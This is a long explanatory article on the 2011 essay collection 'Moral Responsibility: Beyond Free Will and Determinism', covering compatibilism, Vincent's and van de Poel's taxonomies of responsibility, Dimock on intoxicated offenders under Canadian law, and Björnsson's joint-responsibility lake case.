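# Moral Responsibility: Beyond Free Will and Determinism (2011), the collection edited by Nicole Vincent, Ibo van de Poel and Jeroen van den Hoven

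## What the book sets out to do

*Moral Responsibility: Beyond Free Will and Determinism* is a collection of thirteen chapters on what it takes for a person or group to be responsible for something. Nicole Vincent, Ibo van de Poel and Jeroen van den Hoven edited it, and Springer published it in August 2011. The contributors mostly discuss particular disputes, such as whether drunkenness excuses a crime, whether people should pay for illnesses they helped to bring on, and who is responsible for climate change. Much philosophical writing on responsibility starts with the old debate about determinism and whether anyone is ever responsible at all. The contributors mostly set this debate aside and accept one side's answer to it.

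### Determinism and the compatibilist answer

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) presents two arguments that determinism rules out free will. The first is that a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, and if determinism is true, the actual past leaves only one possible future. The second is that a person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of what she does, and if determinism is true, conditions sufficient for her action were in place before she was born. Since free will is usually considered necessary for moral responsibility, either argument, if sound, would mean that determinism rules out moral responsibility too.

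Compatibilism is the view that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Earlier compatibilists, including Hume, attacked the argument about alternatives directly. They held that saying someone was able to do otherwise means only that she would have done otherwise had she wanted to, which can be true in a deterministic world. A simple counterexample in the encyclopedia refutes this analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of it, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. The analysis implies that she was able to pick up the blond puppy, because she would have done so had she wanted to. But she was not able to, because her condition made her incapable of wanting to.

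Many later compatibilists gave up the premise instead. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for an action they could not have avoided. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out what responsibility requires if Frankfurt is right. Their answer is guidance control, which an agent has when the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. A "mechanism" is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit.

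A driver turns right at a junction because the bakery is on that side. Unknown to her, the steering has a fault, and the car would have gone right even if she had tried to go left. She had no alternative, but she has guidance control because she steered right for her own reasons and would have tried to go the other way if she had seen a sign that the road was closed. A driver whose arm jerks the wheel to the right during a seizure lacks guidance control, although the car follows the same path, because no sign would have changed the arm's movement.

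Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. It need not respond to every good reason, but there must be at least some circumstances in which it would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Weak-willed people therefore remain responsible when they see why they should stop but don't. The mechanism becomes the agent's own when she comes to see herself as someone whose choices have effects in the world and as a fair target for other people's praise and resentment. Determinism rules out none of this, because responsiveness depends on what the same mechanism would do if the reasons were different, and a fully determined agent can meet that condition.

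### The editors' case for moving on

Vincent and van de Poel (2011), in their *Introduction*, begin with Fischer and Ravizza and two earlier compatibilists, Jay Wallace and Daniel Dennett. They read all four as holding that responsible agents are people with certain competences or capacities, not people whose actions have no causes. They accept this idea but object to what philosophers have done with it since. They call defending responsibility against determinism "a potentially endless and largely negative enterprise", because it can go on for as long as anyone dissents. In their view, this work may strengthen the foundations of compatibilist theory, but it neither builds on them nor gives guidance on applying the theory to practical cases. The contributors are therefore meant to extend the theory or apply it.

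The book makes an argument about where philosophers should spend their effort. Going "beyond free will and determinism" means, in effect, starting from the compatibilist answer. The book does not refute incompatibilism, and the editors do not claim that it does. An apparently earlier title, *Compatibilist Responsibility*, made this starting point clearer. The volume has that title on Michael Smith's publications page, which also gives his chapter a different title, *Beyond Belief, Desire, and Rationality* (2011), and in the university record for Brown (2011), *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences*.

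A free-will sceptic such as Derk Pereboom will object that the contributors have assumed the very thing in dispute. Pereboom denies that anyone is responsible in the sense of basic desert, where a wrongdoer deserves blame or punishment simply for having knowingly done wrong, whatever good or harm the blame may do. Pereboom argues for this with four cases in which a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists steer Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed Plum at the start of life. In the third, a strict upbringing has the same effect, and in the fourth there is only ordinary determinism. In every case Plum meets the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility, including responsiveness to reasons. If Plum is not to blame in the first case, and no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference, then Plum is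 not to blame in the last.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* counts such manipulation cases as a problem for Fischer's view in particular. Fischer gives what Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, calls a "soft-line" reply, on which manipulated agents are responsible in some of the cases and not in others. Anyone who gives this reply must name a condition that the non-responsible agents fail to meet, and the natural candidate is ownership of the mechanism. The dispute is unresolved, and it bears on the book. If Pereboom is right, guidance control does not make anyone deserve to suffer, so showing that a drunk offender had it earlier in the evening would not show that the offender deserves to suffer.

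An ambitious reply open to the editors would borrow from Peter Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). In *Minimal Optimism*, Emilsson (2024) gives the name "Strawson's Promise" to the hope that philosophers can leave the traditional debate behind because the truth of determinism is irrelevant to whether we are responsible beings. Emilsson devoted a doctoral thesis to how the promise might be fulfilled, six decades after Strawson's essay, which suggests that nobody should assume it already has been.

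A better, more modest reply is that many of the book's questions do not depend on basic desert. Even a sceptic needs an account of who should make sure a building is safe and who should pay when it is not. Pereboom also keeps a place for forward-looking blame, which aims to protect people and repair relationships. This reply covers duties, repair and the sharing of costs, but not retributive punishment, another of the book's topics, which people justify by what the offender deserves. Conclusions about retributive punishment hold only if compatibilism is true.

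### From a Delft conference to a book

The book grew out of a conference, "Moral Responsibility: Neuroscience, Organization & Engineering", held at Delft University of Technology on 24–27 August 2009. The announcement, *Moral Responsibility* (2009), listed its themes as responsibility in neuroscience and the law, collective and individual responsibility, and responsibility in science and engineering. Van de Poel presented an early version of chapter 3 there, and Diana Abad presented an early version of chapter 8.

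Van de Poel's chapter also belongs to "Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks", a research programme funded by the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research. The programme was about the division of responsibility among the many people who develop a technology together. Doorn acknowledges the same grant in a Delft doctoral thesis, *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011). Van den Hoven was the thesis's promotor, the professor who formally supervises a Dutch doctorate, and van de Poel was its copromotor.

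Van den Hoven contributed to the book only as co-editor. Only Vincent and van de Poel signed the introduction, so the case for moving on from determinism is theirs, and none of the arguments in the chapters should be credited to van den Hoven. This matters because later writers on technology often know his name best of the three.

The volume contains less engineering than a reader would expect from the conference title. Its practical fields are mainly criminal law, welfare and climate policy. No chapter has neuroscience or engineering in its title, and the engineering is chiefly in van de Poel's contribution, which discusses a structural engineer. Van de Poel also pursued the subject in *Editors' overview* (Doorn and van de Poel 2011), which introduced a group of papers on responsibility in technology and engineering for the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* and was published online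 two months before the book.

### The chapters

The two chapters after the introduction discuss what the word "responsible" means. Vincent sorts its senses into a taxonomy, and van de Poel asks how a duty to look after something in the future relates to blame for what has already happened. Much of the vocabulary in the rest of the book comes from these two chapters.

Chapters 4 to 7 are about capacities and what follows when someone lacks them or fails to use them. In *Beyond Belief and Desire*, Smith (2011) begins with the standard philosophical account, which explains an action by a desire and a belief. For example, someone puts the kettle on because she wants tea and believes that this is the way to get it. Smith argues that this account cannot explain even the simplest action, because a person can have the desire and the belief without putting them together. He concludes that she must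 also exercise a capacity to be instrumentally rational, that is, to fit means to ends.

Adding that element makes it possible to distinguish failing to exercise a rational capacity one has from lacking the capacity, which the older account treated as the same failure. Smith uses this distinction to explain when people are responsible for wrongdoing, and draws what Smith calls surprising consequences for what it is to be justified in a moral belief. The "orthonomous" agent of the chapter's subtitle is governed by right reasons, as the autonomous agent is governed by herself. The distinction is valuable to compatibilists because it lets them say that someone who left a capacity unused "could have done better" without requiring an uncaused choice.

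Judging by its title, chapter 5, "Blame, Reasons and Capacities", also seems to concern the link between fair blame and a person's ability to understand and follow reasons. In chapter 6, Susan Dimock examines whether an intoxicated offender's earlier decision to drink can make up for a later loss of control.

In chapter 7, Jason Benchimol discusses unintentional omissions, which are a problem for any theory that ties responsibility to the will. Benchimol (2012), in *The Significance of Unintentional Omission*, a thesis completed the following year, uses the example of a lifeguard who carelessly falls asleep on duty and so fails to help a struggling swimmer. Because she was asleep, she did not choose to let the swimmer struggle, yet most people would hold her responsible for the failure itself. Benchimol argues that an omission can reflect a person's judgement about how much certain reasons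 matter, here the reasons to stay alert, and that responsibility for the omission requires nothing more. The view is harder to apply to a conscientious lifeguard who nods off once after years of care, since it is not obvious that her lapse reflects any judgement about swimmers. Benchimol claims only that omissions can "at least sometimes" reflect such judgements.

Chapter 8 is about distributive justice. Luck egalitarians hold that society should even out the differences for which people are not responsible and may leave the others alone, because people deserve them. Abad disputes that reason, arguing that desert and responsibility are separate ideas, since a painting or a landscape can deserve admiration without being responsible for anything. If so, a smoker's responsibility for a lung disease does not by itself show that the smoker deserves to go without public treatment, or to pay for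 it. Abad thinks that luck egalitarians can answer critics who misunderstand desert, but that they need a substantive argument each time they move from "he brought it about" to "he should bear the consequences". Anyone who appeals to personal responsibility in a debate about health insurance needs such an argument too.

Chapter 9 is titled "Communicative Revisionism". Revisionists about responsibility think that some part of the concept, or of the practices and attitudes that go with it, needs to change. "Communicative" is the usual label for theories in which blame or punishment conveys a message to the wrongdoer.

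The last four chapters concern outcomes that several people bring about together. The first is an exception to the editors' programme, because Alexander Brown returns to the debate over determinism. He discusses the Transfer of Non-Responsibility principle. Roughly, if nobody is responsible for one fact, and nobody is responsible for that fact's leading to another, then nobody is responsible for the second fact. When the first fact is about the distant past and the second is a present action, the principle leads to incompatibilism without any mention of whether the person could have acted otherwise.

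Fischer and Ravizza tried to refute the principle with counterexamples. In one, a saboteur uses explosives to start an avalanche that crushes an enemy camp, but a natural avalanche from an eroding glacier would have crushed it at the same moment. Nobody is responsible for the glacier's erosion or for what it would have led to, yet the saboteur seems responsible for the fact that an avalanche crushed the camp. Brown replies that such examples are underdescribed. Once the details are filled in, he argues, they concern a particular avalanche with a particular cause, and not the general fact that an avalanche crushed the camp, which is what Fischer and Ravizza needed. If Brown is right, compatibilists who relied on those examples must find another way to resist the principle, which is awkward for a volume whose editors hoped to set foundational questions aside.

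Brown's other criticism bears more on practice. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for a consequence only if it is suitably sensitive to what she does. Brown argues that their account cannot handle ordinary cases in which several people's actions jointly determine the result. Such cases are difficult for the account because, when enough people contribute, the outcome may be the same whatever any one of them does. Responsibility in this situation is the subject of chapter 11, by Gunnar Björnsson, and of the two closing chapters on climate change, whose contributors include Seumas Miller.

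## The ship's captain and the structural engineer: what "responsible" can mean

### Hart's captain

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many things the word "responsible" can mean. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship and the people on it. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He always insisted that the winter storms were responsible, but a criminal court found him responsible for negligence. Hart adds that he is still alive and morally responsible for many deaths.

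Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility": role-, causal, liability- and capacity-responsibility. Karin Boxer discusses the story of the ship's captain in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* and notes that the verb's tense is a clue to which sense is meant. For Hart, saying that a living person "was" responsible for some deaths is a causal claim, while saying that he "is" responsible for them is a claim about liability. Boxer disagrees with Hart about the story's remark that the captain was not "a responsible person". Hart treated this as a kind of role-responsibility, because a responsible person takes duties seriously. Boxer replies that the opposite of having a duty is not having it, whereas the opposite of being a responsible person is being an irresponsible one, and only someone who has duties can be irresponsible.

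Vincent also treats this sense as distinct, calling it virtue-responsibility, and adds outcome-responsibility, which brings the number of senses to six. In *What Do You Mean I Should Take Responsibility for My Own Ill Health?* (2009), she retells the story of Captain Smith, who had a fine record until he drank himself into a stupor and lost his ship and many lives.

| Sense | Meaning | Captain Smith |
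|---|---|---|
| Virtue-responsibility | Being a dependable person who takes duties seriously | He had always been dependable before the last voyage |
| Role-responsibility | The duties a person has because of a social, institutional or moral position | As captain, he had to keep his passengers and crew safe |
| Causal responsibility | Bringing something about, as a storm or a drought can | His lawyer argues that alcohol and a passing depression caused his misconduct |
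| Capacity-responsibility | Having the mental abilities that a person needs to be a proper target of blame | The prosecution's doctors say that he was not depressed when he started drinking |
| Outcome-responsibility | Having a particular event or state of affairs rightly count as one's own doing | The loss of the ship and the lives was his doing |
| Liability-responsibility | Having to bear a burden that others may rightly impose, such as punishment or compensation | He may owe an apology and a prison term, and his employer will probably owe the damages that his insurance does not cover |

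### How the six senses connect

Other philosophers had drawn up lists like this before. Vincent's main addition in chapter 2 is an account of how judgements about one kind of responsibility support judgements about another. John Danaher summarises this account on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

Outcome-responsibility depends on both causal responsibility and role-responsibility. A disaster nearly always has many causes. Captain Smith's ship might have survived in calmer weather, or if nobody had sold him the drink. His role is the reason to single him out, because keeping the ship safe was his duty and not the barman's.

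Capacity matters at an earlier stage because it affects which duties a person can have and which events count as their doing. In *Responsibility* (2009), Vincent describes two children. Jane is eight, makes her own lunch, does her homework and looks out for her older brother. John is seventeen, skips school and keeps a messy bedroom, although his family has seen what he can do when he tries. Jane is responsible in the virtue sense and John in the capacity sense. Because John is capable of more, his family may expect more of him and so can blame him for more.

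Lacking a capacity can excuse a person, whereas good character only gives others a reason to forgive them. Vincent makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own incapacity, so she says that capacity influences a person's duties but does not determine them. Captain Smith was unfit to command by the time he lost his ship, but if the prosecution is right, he was fit when he started drinking and would be responsible for his own incapacity.

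Judgements about liability draw on outcome-responsibility and virtue-responsibility. Normally a person must be responsible for an outcome before others may impose a burden for it, and the person's character then affects how heavy the burden should be. Captain Smith's good record, for example, might earn him a shorter sentence. But his employer will probably pay most of the damages, although nothing in the story suggests that the employer was responsible for the sinking. Outcome-responsibility therefore cannot be strictly necessary for liability, at least where the burden is compensation. A legal system may have good reasons to collect damages from whoever can pay them, or from whoever profits from the voyages.

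### What two people disagree about

These judgements depend on norms as well as facts. Vincent identifies three questions that somebody has to answer by setting a norm: which capacities bring duties and which incapacities excuse, which duties go with a position, and what burdens a responsible person should bear. Outcome-responsibility depends on these choices too, although it can look like a plain report of what happened. Two people who know everything about a voyage may still disagree about whose doing the sinking was, because they disagree about what a captain's duties are.

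In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011), Vincent offers the scheme as a procedure for resolving disputes. In outline, one works out which kind of responsibility each side means, then whether they disagree about a fact or a norm. Suppose Captain Smith's lawyer says that the alcohol was responsible for the disaster, and the prosecutor says that Smith was. They can both be right, because the lawyer's claim is causal and the prosecutor's is about outcome-responsibility. If the lawyer adds that Smith was already depressed when he started drinking, and the prosecutor denies it, they disagree about a fact, and doctors can help. But they may agree that he was well at that point and still disagree about whether his later stupor excuses him. That is a disagreement about a norm, which medical evidence can't settle. The procedure is better at locating such disagreements than at ending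 them, because the two sides still need a moral argument.

Vincent tries the procedure on two familiar debates. Judging by her references and keywords, they concern tort law, which governs compensation for harm, and luck egalitarianism, the theory of distributive justice that Abad examines in chapter 8. Her article on ill health argues in detail about luck egalitarianism, and Danaher illustrates the argument with two patients in *Vincent on the Responsibility-Liability Gap* (2012). Ronald has lung cancer after smoking forty cigarettes a day for most of his adult life. Richard has it because a negligent employer exposed him to asbestos. The state can afford to treat only one of them, and Danaher suspects that most people would choose Richard. Luck egalitarians would explain the choice by saying that Ronald is responsible for his illness.

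Like Abad, Vincent objects that this explanation skips a step. Abad's reason concerns desert, whereas Vincent's is that a claim about the past cannot by itself settle what ought to happen now or what form the burden should take. If a driver has injured a child, the driver's insurer might pay the medical bills, or the driver might have to become the child's carer, and the fact that the driver caused the accident does not show which is right. Vincent suggests that a society could send people who made themselves ill to compulsory cooking classes or detoxification clinics and still give them the same medical treatment as everyone else.

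Deciding how to treat people based on what they did requires what Vincent calls a reactive norm, a rule stating what people responsible for a certain kind of outcome must do or undergo. The rule needs its own justification. In tort law, for example, one might defend the rule that people must pay for the losses they cause by arguing that it makes drivers more careful or that corrective justice demands it. In Vincent's view, someone who complains that a health policy is too harsh on smokers is also giving a reason of this kind, one that bears on what justice requires and does not merely express regret that justice is cold.

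Luck egalitarians can offer reasons too. Vincent quotes Richard Arneson's worry that people who repeatedly behave irresponsibly will drain resources that should go to others. This is an argument for a reactive norm. Someone has to pay for Ronald's treatment, and the other taxpayers had no part in his smoking. Vincent does not refute this argument, but she shows that luck egalitarians need it and that evidence about how far smokers are responsible for their cancers cannot replace it.

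### The engineer who asked whether he felt guilty

Van de Poel's example in chapter 3 is a real engineer, Leslie Robertson, who worked on the structural design of the World Trade Center in New York, whose twin towers collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a television documentary about the collapse, Robertson asks himself, "Do I feel guilty?" Van de Poel noticed that Robertson starts nodding as he asks this, although his spoken answer suggests that he doesn't. Van de Poel suggests that Robertson may be answering two different questions: whether he takes the blame, and whether others would be right to blame him. He seems to nod in answer to the first, meaning that he does take the blame or at least feels very bad about what happened, while his spoken answer to the second seems to be no.

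Van de Poel's distinctions allow both answers to be correct. A person is accountable for an outcome if others may properly call on them to answer for it. Robertson accepted that he was accountable. "Whether strength and reserve strength were in the buildings was my responsibility," he insisted, according to The Irish Times' *How a dream was ruined*. A person is blameworthy only if they also have no adequate excuse.

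Taking responsibility is different again, because Robertson does it himself. On van de Poel's general definition, one person is responsible to another for a past outcome when it is fitting for the other to hold that person responsible. It covers what others may do but not Robertson's own attitude, over which he has some freedom, so he could have taken less on himself. Colleagues told him that the towers had stood long enough for perhaps 25,000 people to get out, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *The Structural Design of the Twin Towers*, but he was still plagued by thoughts about "what we might have done differently", which he could have without being to blame.

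### Two ways of becoming accountable

Van de Poel sets three conditions for holding someone accountable: the person must have the capacity to act responsibly, something they did or failed to do must be causally connected to the outcome, and there must be reasonable grounds to suspect wrongdoing. When all three hold, the accountable person must show that blame would be a mistake. The standard excuses are ignorance and compulsion, both of which Aristotle discussed.

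Ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own fault. It is the natural excuse for Robertson, and its success depends on whether structural engineers in the 1960s should have foreseen and designed for an attack like this one. We can't settle that from how Robertson feels, because it depends partly on the standards of the profession at the time.

The causal condition varies with how someone came to be accountable. One way is to breach a duty and thereby cause harm. For example, an engineer might skip a required check of some calculations and let through an error that brings down a bridge. The engineer's duty was to check the calculations, not to prevent collapses, so the engineer is accountable for the collapse only because the missed check caused it.

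The other way is to neglect a forward-looking responsibility, which van de Poel, following the philosopher Robert Goodin, understands as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. This mainly requires supervision. The responsible person must make sure that some process will produce the right result, check now and then that it is still working, and step in if it is not. She can delegate part of this work, but then she has to supervise the people who do it.

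If she neglects all this and the harm occurs, van de Poel holds her accountable for it without requiring that her neglect caused it. One reason he gives is practical: it is often hard to establish what would have happened if she had done her job. The other is that preventing this harm was her job, so her failure and the harm together seem reason enough to hold her accountable.

### Is the weaker condition fair?

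*Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for the safety of its passengers. She must ensure that the drivers are qualified and that the vehicles are safe and regularly inspected. Nobody expects her to prevent every accident, including those caused by storms and terrorist attacks. To have this responsibility, she only needs to be able to keep passengers safe in normal circumstances.

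Suppose the director has neglected inspections for a year, and a terrorist then blows up a bus that happens to be in perfect order. She seems accountable for the deaths under van de Poel's weaker causal condition, because keeping the passengers safe was her job, she neglected it, and they died.

This is a fair reason for asking the director questions. Van de Poel and Sand argue that accountability requires only a reasonable suspicion that the person had control. If someone slaps you in the middle of a conversation, you may ask why, even if a seizure turns out to have moved the arm. The explanation removes the blame, but it does not make your question improper. Similarly, the victims' families may ask the director what she did about safety, and she may reply that inspections would not have saved anyone.

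It would be unfair to blame the director for the deaths, because the bomb would have killed the passengers whether or not a mechanic had checked the brakes. Van de Poel's 2011 account has a gap here. If ignorance and compulsion are the only excuses, the director is to blame for the deaths as well as for the missed inspections. Van de Poel left control off his list of conditions, remarking only that others sometimes include it. Twelve years later, he and Sand treat control as necessary for blame. They adopt Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, which for outcomes also requires that the outcome be sensitive to what the agent does. The deaths were not sensitive to whether the brakes were checked, so on this view the director is not to blame for them.

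However, van de Poel and Sand also propose a looser test for some outcomes, which requires only that the agent's conduct would make a difference in at least one possible scenario. The director is harder to excuse on that test, since inspections would have saved passengers on a bus with worn brakes. They admit that the test may be too weak because it ignores how the harm actually came about, and the bombed bus is a good reason to share that worry.

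Control matters less when people take on responsibilities for the future. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a resident worried about traffic in her neighbourhood. Others cannot reasonably assign her the job of making the streets safe, because she has no power over speed limits or road works. But if the city council fails to act, she can take on the job herself, provided she reasonably believes she can gain enough control, perhaps by organising her neighbours or winning a seat on the council.

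Taking on such a commitment is usually admirable but not obligatory. It can become obligatory if the problem is serious and urgent, or if the person is unusually well placed to solve it or has a close enough connection with it, for instance because she is partly to blame. It can also be a mistake, since it may keep her from meeting obligations she already has. Robertson could take responsibility in this way for the safety of future buildings, but not for the collapse itself, because nobody can gain control over the past.

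### Where the two schemes differ

Vincent and van de Poel both start from Hart, and their lists overlap, but Robertson is easier to describe in van de Poel's terms. Vincent tends to equate being responsible for an outcome with being open to blame for it, so if Robertson has a good excuse, she must say he was not responsible for the collapse, which suggests he had nothing to answer for. Van de Poel can say that Robertson was rightly called on to explain himself and that his explanation was good enough.

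Van de Poel also divides what Vincent calls role-responsibility into having a task, having a moral obligation to see to something, and having authority over an area. Van de Poel and Sand borrow the example of a diplomat whose government asks them to solve the conflict in the Middle East. The diplomat then has a political task, but in their view it becomes a moral responsibility only if the diplomat voluntarily accepts it, because a solution is beyond the diplomat's present control. Vincent's category includes both moral and official duties, so it does not distinguish between the two.

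Vincent considers liability forward-looking because it concerns what a person must now do, while van de Poel considers it backward-looking because the question arises only once the harm has happened. The label matters little, but Vincent says more about how past conduct leads to present burdens. Van de Poel and Sand leave open whether moral liability requires blame, as Hart thought, or whether causing the harm can be enough, as the legal scholar Tony Honoré argued. Their own example favours Honoré, since someone who has hurt another person during a seizure should still call a doctor.

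Separating accountability from blame is useful in engineering. In *Varieties of responsibility* (2021), van de Poel and Sand point out that holding innovators responsible for a product's failures makes them less willing to learn about its defects and to take responsibility for what comes next. Calling engineers to account also holds them responsible for the past, so the distinction does not remove the problem. But engineers who expect others to listen to an honest excuse have less reason to hide what went wrong.

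## The intoxicated offender and the poisoned lake: responsibility without control

Criminal courts often hold drunk offenders responsible because the offenders caused their own incapacity. One might blame Captain Smith for the same reason. Dimock (2011), in *Please Drink Responsibly*, accepts this reasoning but argues that Canadian courts have used it to convict people it does not cover.

### When intoxication replaces a guilty mind

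A crime normally requires a prohibited act, done consciously and voluntarily, and a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. The guilty mind is usually intention, knowledge or recklessness (knowingly taking a risk). It must concern the prohibited act and occur at about the same time. For some crimes, negligence is enough. A negligent person may be unaware of the risk but fails to act as a reasonable person would have, and criminal courts look for a "marked departure" from that standard.

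Someone who strikes another person while sleepwalking is in a state of automatism, with no conscious control over her body. She has committed no crime, because she neither acted voluntarily nor had a guilty mind. Drink or drugs can produce the same state, with the same lack of control, but courts treat intoxicated people differently.

The distinction between specific and general intent goes back to a British case of 1920, *Director of Public Prosecutions v. Beard*. Crimes of "specific intent", such as murder and theft, require a purpose beyond the act itself, while crimes of "general intent", such as assault and manslaughter, require only that the person does the act consciously. Defendants may argue that they were too drunk to form a specific intent. For crimes of general intent they may not make this argument, and in many jurisdictions prosecutors can prove the guilty mind just by proving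 voluntary intoxication. Dimock calls this the substitution rule.

In 1994 the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception for defendants so drunk that they were close to automatism. Parliament removed the exception for violent crimes the next year by adding section 33.1 to the Criminal Code. Under the old wording of that section, which appears in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2003), anyone who attacked another person in a state of self-induced automatism had departed markedly from reasonable care, no matter how careful they had been beforehand.

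### What a drinker can foresee

The usual defence of the substitution rule is that drunk offenders are to blame for their own condition. Dimock connects this with Fischer and Ravizza's tracing principle. An agent who lacked guidance control when acting can still be responsible if that lack results from an earlier choice that the agent controlled and whose risk was foreseeable. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, a drunk driver may be unable to react when a child steps into the road, but he could have foreseen this when he ordered his drinks.

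Dimock thinks the principle is correct and would cover a person who drinks heavily all evening, since he must notice at some point that he is likely to become impaired. But section 33.1 also applied to many other people, and she illustrates the problem with *R. v. Brenton* (1999).

Brenton shared a marijuana cigarette with his landlady one evening after work, hoping it would help him sleep. He had smoked the drug before without any unusual reaction. This time, smoking at most half a cigarette put him in a state of automatism, in which he assaulted her. The trial judge had a reasonable doubt about whether he had acted voluntarily, but felt compelled to convict him anyway. On appeal, Brenton argued that such an unexpected reaction amounted to involuntary intoxication. Justice Vertes rejected this argument, holding that intoxication is self-induced if a person willingly takes a drug and should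 realise that it might intoxicate them.

Dimock objects that the courts count merely negligent intoxication as voluntary. Brenton could expect to feel relaxed and perhaps a little impaired, but he had no reason to expect to lose control of his body. The problem is that the courts asked about the wrong risk, not that they relied on negligence, since Fischer and Ravizza also ask what a person can reasonably be expected to know. For example, many medicines carry a warning that mixing them with alcohol causes sleepiness. Somebody who ignores it may be negligent about driving home, but has not been warned that they might become violent.

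Dimock's other objection is that later violence is not foreseeable even for most people who get very drunk. She is right that the earlier choice must carry a foreseeable risk of the kind of harm that follows. A defender of the courts might reply that nobody has to foresee the crime itself, since Fischer and Ravizza's principle, as she quotes it, mentions only the risk of losing control. But a person who takes a sleeping pill also knows that she will soon have no control over what she does, and we would not blame her for an assault committed while sleepwalking if she had never sleepwalked before.

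She supports the objection with two figures from a 1988 article by Chester Mitchell. Up to 50% of known crime may involve drug use, in which Mitchell includes alcohol, but under 1% of drunken episodes involve serious crime. If people in a town get drunk 10,000 times and commit 100 serious crimes, 50 of them while drunk, then half of the crimes involve drink, but only one drunken episode in 200 involves a serious crime. A person deciding whether to drink needs to know how often drinking ends in crime. The 50% figure would help a detective who knows there has been a crime and wonders whether the culprit was drunk.

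Even the lower figure, a one-in-200 chance of seriously injuring somebody, would be unacceptable in most pastimes, and Fischer and Ravizza let the required likelihood vary with the context. Dimock requires only that the risk be more than minimal, but does not explain why a risk just below 1% should count as minimal when the harm is grave. An average also hides differences between people, and Dimock agrees that someone who routinely becomes violent when drunk can foresee an assault. Her argument is therefore stronger against a rule that treats all drinkers alike than against convicting particular drinkers.

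Some judges have defended the rule by claiming that getting drunk is always reckless. Dimock replies that recklessness in criminal law concerns a particular act or result, and nobody who orders a drink has every general-intent crime in mind. She also gives the example of Mary, who plans to drink at a party in her own honour. Mary hires caterers, arranges taxis and motel rooms for her guests, and asks a trusted friend to stay sober and watch over her. The friend then dies of an allergic reaction to a rare seafood dish. Mary is drunk and upset, but she has been more careful than most sober hosts.

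The Canadian state's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with the judges' claim. Provincial and territorial governments earned a net $5.2 billion from liquor in the year to March 2008, and the Liquor Control Board of Ontario printed "Please drink responsibly" on its bags. Dimock argues that if drinking were reckless in itself, governments would share the fault.

### *R. v. Brown* and the new section 33.1

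The Supreme Court of Canada struck down section 33.1 in May 2022. Matthew Brown had taken alcohol and magic mushrooms at a party in Calgary, lost his grip on reality, broken into a nearby house and attacked a woman, who suffered permanent injuries. He had no criminal record and no history of mental illness. The judges unanimously restored his trial acquittal, according to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2022). Justice Nicholas Kasirer wrote that the section violated the presumption of innocence because it allowed an intention to become intoxicated to replace an intention to commit a violent offence. It also allowed convictions without proof that the defendant had acted voluntarily.

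The ruling resolves both of Dimock's objections for people like Brenton. Prosecutors could no longer use self-induced intoxication to convict someone who was in a state of automatism, and Justice Kasirer criticised the section for lacking a foreseeability test. But the ruling leaves the substitution rule in place for less extreme cases. As Mullins explains, people accused of violent general-intent crimes can use the defence only if they were in a state akin to automatism. A man who was merely very drunk still cannot argue that he lacked the guilty mind for assault.

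The Court had left room for new legislation, and Parliament rewrote the section less than six weeks later. Under the current wording, in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2022), extremely intoxicated people commit the violent offence if they had earlier "departed markedly from the standard of care" in taking intoxicants. A trial court must consider whether it was foreseeable that the substances could cause extreme intoxication and lead the person to harm someone, as well as anything the person did to avoid the risk.

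The new test comes much closer to the tracing principle because it bases fault on what people did while they still had control, and on the right risks. Brenton would have a good defence, and Mary's precautions would count in her favour. The test still relies on negligence, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that serious crimes require actual awareness of the risk. It also sets no minimum likelihood of harm, so judges must decide whether a danger as rare as Mitchell's figure suggests is foreseeable.

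Another difficulty is that the new section makes a careless drug-taker guilty of the assault itself, rather than of a separate offence of dangerous intoxication. Tracing can explain why he is responsible for the victim's injuries, but it doesn't show that he is as much to blame as someone who meant to cause them. A court would need another reason to punish the two alike.

### Three strangers and a lake

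The tracing principle doesn't help when nobody had control over the outcome at any stage. Björnsson (2010) describes such a case in *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control*, the draft of chapter 11. Alice, Bill and Cecil each keep a small boat on the same lake. One spring day each paints their boat and pours the leftover solvent into the water, unaware that the others are doing the same. Each knows that this could harm wildlife but can't be bothered to dispose of the solvent safely. All the fish die. One dose would not have killed them, but any two would have.

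Alice, Bill and Cecil could each truthfully plead that the fish would have died anyway. If this excuses all three, nobody is responsible for the deaths, although only the three people's carelessness killed the fish. Nearly everyone to whom Björnsson described the case thought the three were responsible for the deaths, and not just for being reckless.

In a variant of The Lake, a natural process in the mud has released just enough poison to kill the fish, and Adam recklessly adds his solvent to the water. Björnsson reports that most people are reluctant to call Adam responsible for the dead fish. Yet Adam did exactly what Alice did, for the same reason, and made just as little difference. Only the source of the rest of the poison has changed. Björnsson concludes that the responsibility in The Lake is essentially joint, so we can't work it out by judging each person separately and adding up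 the results.

One could instead say that Alice is responsible because her dose belongs to a pair that was enough to kill the fish. Björnsson answers with a variation in which Alice builds a device that will empty her bucket into the lake only if the others pour in too little solvent. Bill and Cecil pour in enough, so the device never operates. Her device and Bill's dose would together have guaranteed the outcome, but she is clearly not responsible for it. Adam's case is also a problem for this view, since his dose and part of the natural poison were together enough to kill the fish.

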